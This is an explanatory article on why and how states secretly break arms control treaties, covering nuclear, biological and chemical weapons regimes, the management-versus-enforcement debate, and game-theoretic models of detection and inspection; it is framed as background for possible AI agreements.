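# Deliberate secret violation of arms control treaties, and what it implies for agreements on AI

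## The treaties, and what counts as cheating on purpose

In arms control treaties, states promise to limit, give up or never acquire certain weapons. Most states keep most of these promises, but a few governments have deliberately broken them while claiming to comply. The best-known cases are those of the Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Syria, and concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). Scholars study them to learn why governments cheat, how other states found out and what, if anything, made the cheating stop. The answers are also relevant to proposals for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which governments could accept and secretly break.

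The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but relied on national honor alone. Its drafters called the ban "binding alike the conscience and the practice of nations" and provided no way to check for a breach or respond to one. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, call it the first modern multilateral disarmament treaty. Negotiators gave many later treaties more ways to detect and respond to violations, though unevenly, and the differences matter a good deal to a government considering cheating.

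### Four sets of rules

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into two groups. States that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but may not pass them on or help others make them. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, in the words of the treaty text published by the UN's disarmament office.

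That right makes compliance hard to check, because much nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Article III therefore requires each non-nuclear member to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting to negotiate. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), they apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state declares its materials and sites, and inspectors compare this declaration with what they find. For two decades this left a large gap. Dorn and Scott point out that safeguards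 did not include searches of undeclared sites, which is how Iraq could store some 400 tonnes of uranium without the IAEA's knowledge. The IAEA can now request a special inspection, beyond the routine ones, when a state's information is insufficient, and states can sign an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more ways to find undeclared work.

The NPT doesn't specify what happens to a violator, but the IAEA's Statute fills part of the gap. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, can call on a state to remedy a breach, cut off technical aid, recall materials, suspend privileges and report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Edward Ifft, a retired US State Department official, observes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that the Board's authority covers only safeguards, not every promise in the treaty. A member can also leave the NPT by giving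 three months' notice and naming the extraordinary events that have put its supreme interests at risk.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons, but no inspectorate checks whether members obey. Members that suspect a breach can consult one another or ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI, as summarized in *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN disarmament office. The Council's five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union and now include Russia, can veto its decisions. Negotiators worked on a protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States pulled out of the talks in 2001. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report by an international expert group from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy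 (GCSP), explains why inspection was difficult. The quantities of prohibited material can be so small that a violator hardly needs a factory, and companies and defense laboratories feared that inspectors would learn legitimate secrets. More recently, Kazakhstan (2024) proposed a new international agency to serve the convention.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has the most extensive verification system of the three treaties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they already have. Each member must declare its holdings to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) within thirty days of the treaty taking effect for it, and the OPCW then sends inspectors. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification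 or demand a challenge inspection.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out penalties in steps. If the OPCW's Executive Council asks a state to correct a problem and the state misses the deadline, the conference of all members may restrict or suspend its rights. Dorn and Scott think the state could lose its vote but not its membership. If banned activity may seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures. It must bring cases of "particular gravity" to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

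Iraq, by contrast, did not negotiate its disarmament duties of 1991. After a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Security Council imposed them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April by twelve votes to one, required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and all nuclear weapons work and weapon-usable material. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held. A new UN Special Commission would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites and the IAEA the nuclear ones, and the Commission could add any location it chose to the list. The ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), Iraq's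 ambassador told reporters that the resolution "infringes on the sovereignty of my country". The formal cease-fire depended on Iraq's acceptance, which came three days after the vote. Some of Iraq's hidden work also breached the NPT, which it had already joined. But a government that freely joins a treaty has at least judged it worth signing, and Iraq's government had made no such judgment about Resolution 687.

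Side by side, the rules look like this:

| Agreement | What it bans | Who checks | What can formally follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five states; helping others to do so | IAEA, through safeguards | Special inspection; demand for a remedy; loss of aid and privileges; report to the Security Council; members may withdraw on three months' notice |
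| BWC (1972) | Developing, making, keeping or transferring biological weapons | No inspectorate | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council; members may withdraw on three months' notice |
| CWC (1993) | Developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons | OPCW | Consultation; challenge inspection; suspension of rights; collective measures; referral to the Security Council; members may withdraw on 90 days' notice |
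| Resolution 687 (1991) | Iraqi nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles with a range above 150 km | UN Special Commission and IAEA | Inspection of any site the Commission names; continued embargo; further Security Council action; no right to withdraw |

No international police force enforces these treaties. The legal scholar Treasa Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, describes the usual sequence as a compliance "ladder" that runs from consultation and fact-finding to sanctions. Each step requires enough political support, and even then states often manage a dispute without resolving it. Scholars disagree about whether help and consultation or the threat of punishment does more to make states comply.

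### What makes a violation deliberate

Breaking a treaty rule is a legal breach whatever the state's reason. The GCSP's experts define non-compliance as a party's failure to meet its treaty obligations, which covers a late form as well as a secret bomb. Deliberate secret violation is a much narrower category. It requires that the state's leaders knew the rule forbade the act, chose to commit it anyway, and organized its concealment.

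A dispute over a treaty's wording does not count as deliberate cheating, because the state may not have known it was breaking the rule. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests only if they sent no radioactive "debris" across the testing state's borders. The equally authentic Russian text used *osadki*, which is closer to "fallout". The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about whether Soviet tests had broken the treaty, and Ifft recalls that part of the argument was about those two words. Nuclear safeguards law has a similar problem. A paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) attributes a debate about what counts as non-compliance to differences in terminology between the governing documents.

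A state that breaches a treaty because it lacks the means to comply has not chosen to do so. Destroying chemical weapons safely takes special plants and a great deal of money. In 2007, ten years after the CWC took effect, the GCSP's experts reported that members had eliminated only about a quarter of the world's 71,000 tonnes. Russia held the largest share and relied partly on foreign funds to build its destruction plants.

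Missed deadlines usually involve no concealment, even when a government deliberately lets the date pass. According to the website Hiroshima for Peace, five non-nuclear members of the NPT still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in November 2022, despite the eighteen-month limit, and their names were public.

A violation also counts as deliberate only if the country's leaders decided on it. Ifft lists mistakes by industry, and by military commanders who misunderstand their obligations, among the ordinary technical violations. He says these are so common that under a zero-tolerance policy the United States would be a violator too.

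How serious a violation is does not depend on whether it was deliberate, and a leader may secretly break a minor rule. The legal term for a serious violation is "material breach", which covers the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and a clumsy bureaucracy may commit one without meaning to.

Some conduct that looks like cheating is lawful, such as preparing for the day a state leaves a treaty. Ifft notes that the negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban explicitly decided that preparing for a test would not be a violation. An NPT member might likewise build up a peaceful nuclear industry, give three months' notice of withdrawal, and only then turn to weapons. Many officials rightly call this a dangerous loophole, but a government that uses it has not secretly broken the treaty. A secret violator could also withdraw, but it prefers to remain a member because it keeps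 the benefits of membership and gives other states less reason for alarm.

In practice, deliberate violations are hard to identify because violators try to make them look innocent. Dorn and Scott found very few cases since the Second World War of a state openly violating a disarmament treaty it belonged to. Even North Korea offered excuses and claimed full compliance while it was shutting out IAEA inspectors. Soviet officials twice covered up real violations with stories that some people in the West accepted as plausible, and Moscow later admitted both violations. At the time, outsiders see a puzzling fact and an explanation for it. Proof that the explanation was a lie, and that leaders knew it, tends to come years later or never.

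### Monitoring and verification

Ifft distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data relevant to an obligation, from verification, which is the judgment political authorities make about whether a state is complying with it. In everyday speech, people use "verification" for everything that inspectors and satellites do.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, shows that judging compliance can be difficult even when monitoring works. Seismometers recorded Soviet explosions clearly enough, but it was hard to convert the size of a tremor into the size of a bomb. American officials accused Moscow of breaches that, in Ifft's view, the evidence may not always have justified. He sees some merit in separating monitoring from judgments about compliance. Inspectors on bilateral treaties may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which makes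 their visits less confrontational and leaves the verdict to people who can also weigh information from other sources.

Those other sources include national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other remote methods a state uses to watch other states. The United States has far more of these than anyone else, and intelligence services rarely share everything they know, for fear of exposing how they learned it. An international inspectorate may therefore have to judge without some of the evidence, and a small state with no satellites has to trust someone else's judgment. Governments also disagree about who should decide whether a state has broken a treaty. The United States long held that each state must reach its own conclusion, and it resisted giving the OPCW a vote on compliance. The IAEA's Board has nonetheless found Iraq (in 1991) and North Korea (in 1993) in violation of their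 safeguards agreements.

Whoever decides, a violation is easier to prove than compliance. One hidden warhead proves a violation, but even after a hundred clean inspections, the inspectors may have gone to the wrong place or come in the wrong month. Ifft warns that this principle, taken to extremes, would keep any compliance dispute from ever ending. He also recalls false alarms during the Cold War, when observers mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites.

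### Studying what governments hide

Only exposed violations are on record. A state that cheats and never gets caught looks the same from outside as one that complies, so nobody can say what share of treaty members have cheated or what share of cheats inspectors catch. The known cases also over-represent governments that had powerful enemies watching them, lost a war, or collapsed and left their files behind. A secure government with careful officials is less likely to be exposed. One missed case was Libya, which renounced its secret weapons programs in 2003. The GCSP's report counts them among the things the international system had failed to detect.

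A list of exposed cases makes detection seem better than it is, because every case on it was detected. It may also make cheating seem more common than it is, if it includes accusations that were never confirmed.

Researchers have unusually varied evidence. Defectors described the Soviet biological weapons program, and archives later filled in parts of their account. For Iraq, researchers have captured government records and the results of a search that followed the 2003 invasion. IAEA analysts measured nuclear material in North Korea and found discrepancies with the country's declaration. In Syria, investigators collected field samples, and a successor government has since taken over. American satellites photographed a Soviet radar, and American intelligence tracked a Russian missile.

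A sample, a measurement or a photograph can show that something forbidden exists or has happened, but it seldom shows who ordered it or whether the country's leaders knew they were breaking a rule. To establish that, researchers need documents or people who were present when the decisions were made. However, defectors may exaggerate, and officials who are hiding a weapons program have good reason to destroy the documents.

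## Management or enforcement: the argument about why states break treaties

In the 1990s, scholars of international law and politics argued over why states comply with treaties. Supporters of the managerial approach think that most breaches should be resolved through consultation, help and transparency. Supporters of the enforcement approach think that a demanding treaty holds only if a would-be violator expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. The disagreement affects how governments design treaties, because the managerial approach relies mainly on inspectors, technical aid and committees that settle disputes, while the enforcement approach also requires a credible response to a state that inspectors catch.

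### The managerial case

The best-known statement of the managerial view is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), by Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. They start from the assumption that states tend to keep their treaties, which they acknowledge is unproven. Lawyers often repeat the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, but it's hard to see how anyone could check it. For example, it's unclear how a researcher should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes think the rival claim, that states comply only when it suits them, is just as untestable, so they choose the assumption they find more useful for improving treaties.

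Chayes and Chayes also give reasons for finding it plausible. Governments have limited time for decisions, so officials follow an established rule unless circumstances have clearly changed, and an official who proposes outright violation would find it hard to justify. States negotiate treaties, sometimes for a decade, and need not sign one that goes against their interests. A promise also changes how others react to the same act. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defenses against long-range missiles, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built such a defense, and the United States would have responded with its own defense or a similar step. Chayes and Chayes argue that building it in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and damaged cooperation for a long time.

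When a state falls short, they look first for one of three explanations: unclear wording, lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. Governments sometimes exploit unclear wording. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it modified them, although it had promised not to deliberately hide such things from Soviet satellites. Even the poorest state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union's successor states might lack the capacity to destroy the weapons that Moscow had agreed to destroy. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) gave both sides seven years to make their cuts, so their arsenals would still have been far above the final limits after two years.

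Chayes and Chayes treat these explanations as legal defenses, which count only if the state has acted in good faith. They also think a treaty can survive a fair amount of non-compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. In the 1980s, for example, US presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations but did not seriously try to leave the treaties.

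Sanctions have only a small role under this diagnosis. Chayes and Chayes call them costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. In a separate manuscript they added that the legitimacy of unilateral sanctions is suspect because only the major powers can impose them. They propose better procedures for settling disputes to deal with unclear wording, and technical and financial help to deal with incapacity. They also propose transparency, to make it more likely that governments will bring their policies into line with the treaty over time.

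They say these measures work together as persuasion. Other members ask a suspected state to explain itself, check the explanation, and offer help if the problem is real. This resolves the honest failures. A state that is cheating deliberately eventually runs out of excuses and must either obey or break the rule openly, which even a powerful government finds uncomfortable. Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Moscow defended for years before admitting that it broke the ABM Treaty. The United States had also tied future arms agreements to the radar's fate, so persuasion was not the only pressure on Moscow.

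### What the managerial view concedes about deliberate cheats

Chayes and Chayes allow for deliberate violation, especially where circumstances have changed since the original bargain. They accept that some governments joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them. They play down coercion "except in egregious cases", which leaves some room for punishing the worst offenders. They claim that willful violation is infrequent, but the evidence for this is thin. They appeal to general familiarity with foreign affairs and, in a footnote, cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He found only forty interesting cases in two centuries of American history in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. A survey of the United States can't show how often closed governments cheat in secret.

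Two of their own examples are weaker than they first appear. In an article published in the spring of 1993, they praised the pressure that had led North Korea to sign a safeguards agreement and admit inspectors, but the IAEA's Board found North Korea in violation that same year. They also cited Iraq's repeated retreats in showdowns with UN inspectors as a possible success for persuasion, but Iraq had just lost a war and was under an embargo.

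The argument about bureaucratic habit is also incomplete, because officials and lawyers can object to a violation only if they know about it, and a leader who wants to cheat can keep it from them.

The managerial approach relies mostly on the fear of exposure to deter deliberate cheats. In the manuscript already mentioned, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery lowers the expected benefit of cheating and "would thus deter violation regardless of the prospect of sanctions". This is plausible when a violation is valuable only while it stays secret. A government that hides extra missiles to gain a surprise advantage loses the surprise when its rival finds them and adjusts. The argument is much less plausible for nuclear weapons, because a bomb that everyone knows about can still deter an attack. Even with the missiles, the benefit disappears only because the rival responds,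 and the enforcement school asks whether it will.

### The reply: easy treaties are easy to keep

Three years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties and do so with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They explained why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has harmed the music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, Haydn instead of Mahler, and her count doesn't reflect how hard the music is.

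States choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that states keep any promise they make, or that they make only promises that are easy to keep. To distinguish these possibilities, Downs and colleagues propose measuring the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. What they would have done cannot be observed, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend in the years before. They admit that both estimates are crude.

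Chayes and Chayes had already conceded much of this point. They wrote that negotiators who doubt that others will comply may settle for a looser agreement, but that it could be a first step towards a stricter one. The remaining dispute is whether states can take the later steps without some threat of punishment.

### How much punishment a deeper treaty needs

Downs and colleagues model two states that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider a treaty to cut them equally. Both gain if both cut, but in any single period each does better by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a set number of periods. The treaty is stable if a state that cheats loses at least as much from this punishment as it gained.

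Let T be what a state gains from the treaty in each period, and D what it gains in a period when it cheats and the other complies. Let n be the number of punishment periods. The discount factor δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. If punishment wipes out the treaty's benefits while it lasts, the treaty holds when

D − T ≤ T × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is the present value of the benefits lost afterwards. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 percent. A state that cheats then loses 1.85 periods' worth of treaty benefits (0.95 + 0.9025) if the punishment lasts two periods, and 19 periods' worth (0.95 ÷ 0.05) if it never ends. Those 19 periods' worth are the upper limit on the future losses that can deter a state from cheating.

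In the model used by Downs and colleagues, a 5 percent tariff cut needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits, so the punishment has to last longer. At a cut of 37.19 percent it has to last forever, and a deeper treaty would fail whatever the two states threatened. The size of a punishment therefore depends on what the cheat stood to gain and need not match the harm to the other side. Downs and colleagues say that fairness has to come second.

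The exact percentages depend on the model's curves, so they shouldn't be carried over to weapons. More important, the injured state in the model sees the violation and responds in the next period. If a state can hide its cheating for years, punishment comes late or never, and the same treaty needs a heavier threat. Models of secret arming, covered in the next section, include the chance of escaping notice. Weapons also differ from tariffs in that retaliation can cancel the advantage of a high tariff fairly quickly, whereas a state that has built a bomb in secret still has it while others punish it.

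### Warships, missiles and oil tankers

Downs and colleagues then tested the managerial explanations against the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, in which the main naval powers limited their warships. They say specialists regard it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time and the one with the most compliance problems.

The treaty let members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga displaced about 36,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship Yamato, which was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced and carried eighteen-inch guns instead of sixteen-inch ones. Yamato is a poor example of treaty-breaking because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the naval treaties,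 but the other ships are enough to show that several governments exceeded the limits.

Unclear wording explains some of the violations. Japan had promised not to fortify the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, but the treaty never defined "fortification" or "naval base". The tonnage limits, however, were plain numbers, and countries that could build such ships could surely measure their tonnage. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues quote, wrote that the Japanese broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". He also found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. Greater transparency would therefore have helped, as the managerial school would expect, but perhaps only a little, given how the United States handled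 the violations it knew about. Downs and colleagues admit that any account of how the members could have stopped the cheating is speculation.

By contrast, most arms agreements after 1945 required little. The interim agreement that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but allowed both sides more submarine missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers and bombers. But it let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 percent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent. Good compliance with limits like these is weak evidence of how states would treat strict ones.

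Other agreements went much deeper. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and their warheads by 40 percent. Neither had much formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that there is "no easy answer" to these cases and are inclined to count them as deep agreements that needed little enforcement. But they also question how deep the treaties really were. They argue that the Soviet Union of the earlier arms race no longer existed, so its behavior is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties, just as Germany's wartime behavior is a poor guide to what it would have done without NATO.

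The argument that the signatory had changed is weak, at least for the INF Treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Political change under Mikhail Gorbachev may still explain the agreement, but if supporters of enforcement can discount any deep treaty this way, their theory becomes very hard to refute. Russia eventually broke the treaty, as a later section describes, which fits the enforcement view better than the treaty's early years do.

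Both schools also cite the reduction of oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. The members of the UN's maritime agency then required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes point out that port authorities could easily check for the tanks, and that oil companies had come to support the requirement under pressure from environmentalists. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Because the new rule made violations both easier to detect and more expensive, we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

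### What happens after detection

In 1961, when the United States was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, most of the debate was about how to detect a secret test. The nuclear strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after one was detected. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) reviews his answer. Iklé argued that even a very good inspection system won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected the injured state to hesitate, because a response might put its other policies at risk. He had little faith in world opinion, since people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions might work on a cautious violator, but doubted that they would work without military measures behind them.

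Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures bring back the balance that existed before the treaty, for example when the injured state resumes its own tests. He thought this a poor deterrent because the violator gains if it isn't caught and only returns to its starting position if it is. Punitive measures use a military build-up to try to leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. But the injured state must then pay for more defense and accept a more dangerous competition, and the violator may doubt that it will do so.

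This also shows the weakness in the claim that discovery deters violations without sanctions. If exposure only cancels the gain, a government that might escape notice still has a reason to cheat, unless the secret program itself costs more than the likely benefit.

Brad Roberts, a defense analyst, reviewed Iklé's argument forty years later. By then the United States had joined more than thirty arms control agreements, and governments had many more tools, including specialized inspectorates and an active Security Council, but he concluded that the problem had "changed hardly at all". Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored a violator's compliance without a change of regime like Russia's. He also described obstacles that Iklé hadn't foreseen. A violation may threaten only a few members of a global treaty, so Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian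 states took little in Iraq. Sometimes the earlier balance couldn't be restored, since the United States wasn't going to answer a Russian breach by rebuilding the biological arsenal it had given up. And many governments had stopped trusting American evidence after earlier accusations failed to convince them.

Roberts was pessimistic partly because he, like many people, mistakenly believed that Iraq still had illicit weapons programs. Antonia Chayes (2006), writing in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* after the 2003 invasion, noted that UN inspectors had judged Iraq more accurately than American intelligence had. She suggested that the presence of inspectors until 1998 may have contributed to Saddam Hussein's decision to get rid of his weapons. If so, efforts to restore Iraq's compliance had worked better than Roberts knew, though sanctions and the threat of force backed the inspectors.

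Chayes had also become less confident that anything would deter the hardest cases. She doubted that even well-targeted sanctions could stop leaders determined to build nuclear weapons, and warned that the threat of invasion might encourage other governments to develop them in secret. She called the commitments in the Cold War treaties "shallow" but noted that the two superpowers had rarely broken them, which is close to what Downs and colleagues had said.

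### What would count against each side

The managerial approach would be hard to defend if capable governments often broke clear rules on purpose and continued after others confronted them with the evidence. Interwar Japan comes close, but the United States seldom confronted it. The enforcement approach would be hard to defend if states had kept several demanding treaties for decades with no prospect of punishment, or if deliberate cheats had stopped because of consultation and help alone. Either kind of evidence is hard to recognize. Because a threat that works never has to be carried out, a state that complies out of fear of retaliation looks the same from outside as one that complies out of habit.

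Both sides accept that most states keep most treaties, that deliberate violations happen and that transparency matters. Downs and colleagues expect the best enforcement to come from states acting individually rather than from a central authority. They also think that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in the worst cases, and their ABM example relies on the fear of a hostile American reaction, which the enforcement school would count as a punishment.

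Later researchers largely stopped arguing about the labels "management" and "enforcement." According to *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), a review of the field by the political scientist Beth Simmons, the dominant view is that a treaty without an outside enforcer must be self-enforcing. On this view, each side complies as long as it gains more from keeping the agreement than from ending it, and the prospect of losing its partners' cooperation and its own reputation deters it from breaking the treaty. Simmons also notes that reputation may be a weaker deterrent where others can't easily observe a state's behavior, which is the situation a secret violator tries to create.

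Her review describes another safeguard, which works before a state joins. Insincere governments are more likely to stay out if joining requires them to win over a legislature or give something up in advance. A dictator who has no independent parliament to persuade can join much more easily even if he plans to cheat, so his signature is weak evidence of his intentions.

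## Models of when a state gains by cheating in secret

When no outside party will enforce a treaty, a government tempted to cheat weighs what it could gain against what its partners could take away. Game theorists have written this choice as equations to show what it depends on. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model secret arming to explain why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off. They think the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state that wants to be believed can allow inspections. They ask why states so often refuse them.

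### The choice to arm under a treaty

In the model, two states disagree over something they both want, such as territory, and one of them can try to build a new weapon. Its rival can bargain or take a costly step such as starting an arms race, imposing sanctions or invading. The model treats these steps alike. Under an arms control deal, the arming state agrees to give up the weapon and the rival settles the dispute on more generous terms. The rival withdraws those terms if it catches the other state arming anyway, and both then behave as they would have without a deal.

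Whether the deal holds depends on the discount factor δ, which has the same meaning as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, and on five other quantities:

- k is what it costs the state to try to arm for one period.
- λ is the chance that one period's effort succeeds. Success becomes public at once, because the state wants to bargain with its new weapon.
- τ is the detection probability, meaning the chance per period that the rival notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded.
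- The gain is the difference between what the state can expect once it has the weapon and what it can expect if its rival catches and punishes it.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding the cost of arming and of conflict. It is the most the rival can offer for compliance, and so the most a cheat can forfeit.

Suppose the state admits no inspectors and the rival relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and it can hold only if

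δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ × gain

The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose. It loses the surplus if its effort succeeds, because the new weapon ends the deal, or if the effort fails and the rival notices. The right side is the expected benefit of trying, minus the cost. Coe and Vaynman define the transparency requirement as the lowest detection probability that satisfies the condition.

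An invented example shows how the condition behaves. Let holding everything in dispute be worth 1 per period. With δ = 0.95, holding it forever is worth 20. Let λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and the gain = 8. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 = 0.66, and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. The rival must therefore have at least a 27 percent chance per period of noticing the effort. Changing one or two of the numbers gives very different answers:

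| Invented case | λ | S | Detection probability needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 2 | About 27% |
| Arming succeeds twice as fast | 0.2 | 2 | About 68% |
| The surplus is half as large | 0.1 | 1 | About 66% |
| Both changes together | 0.2 | 1 | Even certain detection is not enough |

Detection can deter cheating even when it is far from certain. At the 27 percent threshold, a state that kept trying would have about a 29 percent chance of getting its weapon before its rival noticed. It would still do no better than if it complied, because of what it would lose if the rival noticed first.

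In the table's last row, the state has a one-in-five chance of finishing within a single period, before its rival can react to anything it learns. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short, so that a state can do little arming between one look and the next. Under that assumption, good enough monitoring can always support a deal if the monitoring itself does no harm. The assumption is reasonable for a battleship, which takes years to build, but less so for a weapon that a state could finish between two inspections.

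The condition also suggests which limits are hardest to keep. A state with a skilled nuclear industry needs closer watching because a secret program would succeed sooner. A ban on nuclear weapons needs closer watching than a cap of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters more to a state that has none. Dual-use technology lowers the chance of detection, since a violation looks like ordinary civilian activity. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and don't resemble anything civilian.

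But in this model no state ever secretly breaks a deal it has made. If the condition holds, a state gains nothing by cheating, and if it doesn't, the rival foresees the cheating and offers no deal. Real violations must therefore come from something the model leaves out. A rival may overestimate its ability to detect cheating. Circumstances may change after a state signs, for example if its engineers improve or a new enemy makes the weapon more valuable. Other states may impose the agreement, as they did on Iraq in 1991. A global treaty also offers its members much the same terms, whereas the rival in the model can offer each state enough to make up for what it loses by complying.

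### Why states refuse inspectors

If the rival's own intelligence is too weak, the arming state can admit inspectors and so raise the detection probability. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. The difficulty is that an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and which weapons don't work. The rival could use this to attack more effectively or to arm more cleverly. This is the transparency–security trade-off. It adds a further condition:

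1 + δW<sub>o</sub> − k + δ[λW<sub>n</sub> + (1 − λ)V<sub>c</sub>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W<sub>o</sub> is what the rival can expect from a conflict that it starts while the arming state is open to inspection. W<sub>n</sub> is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon, and V<sub>c</sub> is what it can expect with neither the weapon nor a deal. The rival may be tempted to exploit what its inspectors have learned, and the arming state may be tempted to expel them and arm openly. If these two temptations together exceed the whole value in dispute, no division of it will satisfy both states.

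In the invented example, suppose the arming state expects 14 with the weapon and 6 without it, and the rival expects 12 from a conflict without inside knowledge. These figures match the earlier gain of 8 and surplus of 2. The condition then fails once W<sub>o</sub> rises above about 13.3. Inspections that improved the rival's prospects in a conflict by more than about 11 percent would therefore make the deal fail, however well they detected cheating.

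The severity of the trade-off depends on what is near the thing inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning such material into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants and is hard to disguise. A state could do the weapons work quickly at many military bases and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to visit those bases. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants risks less from a visit than one where the army runs the plants and also protects the government.

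Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors in the 1990s this way. In an online appendix, they show that a state in the model stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would only weaken it in a conflict.

### Evidence from the interwar years and the Cold War

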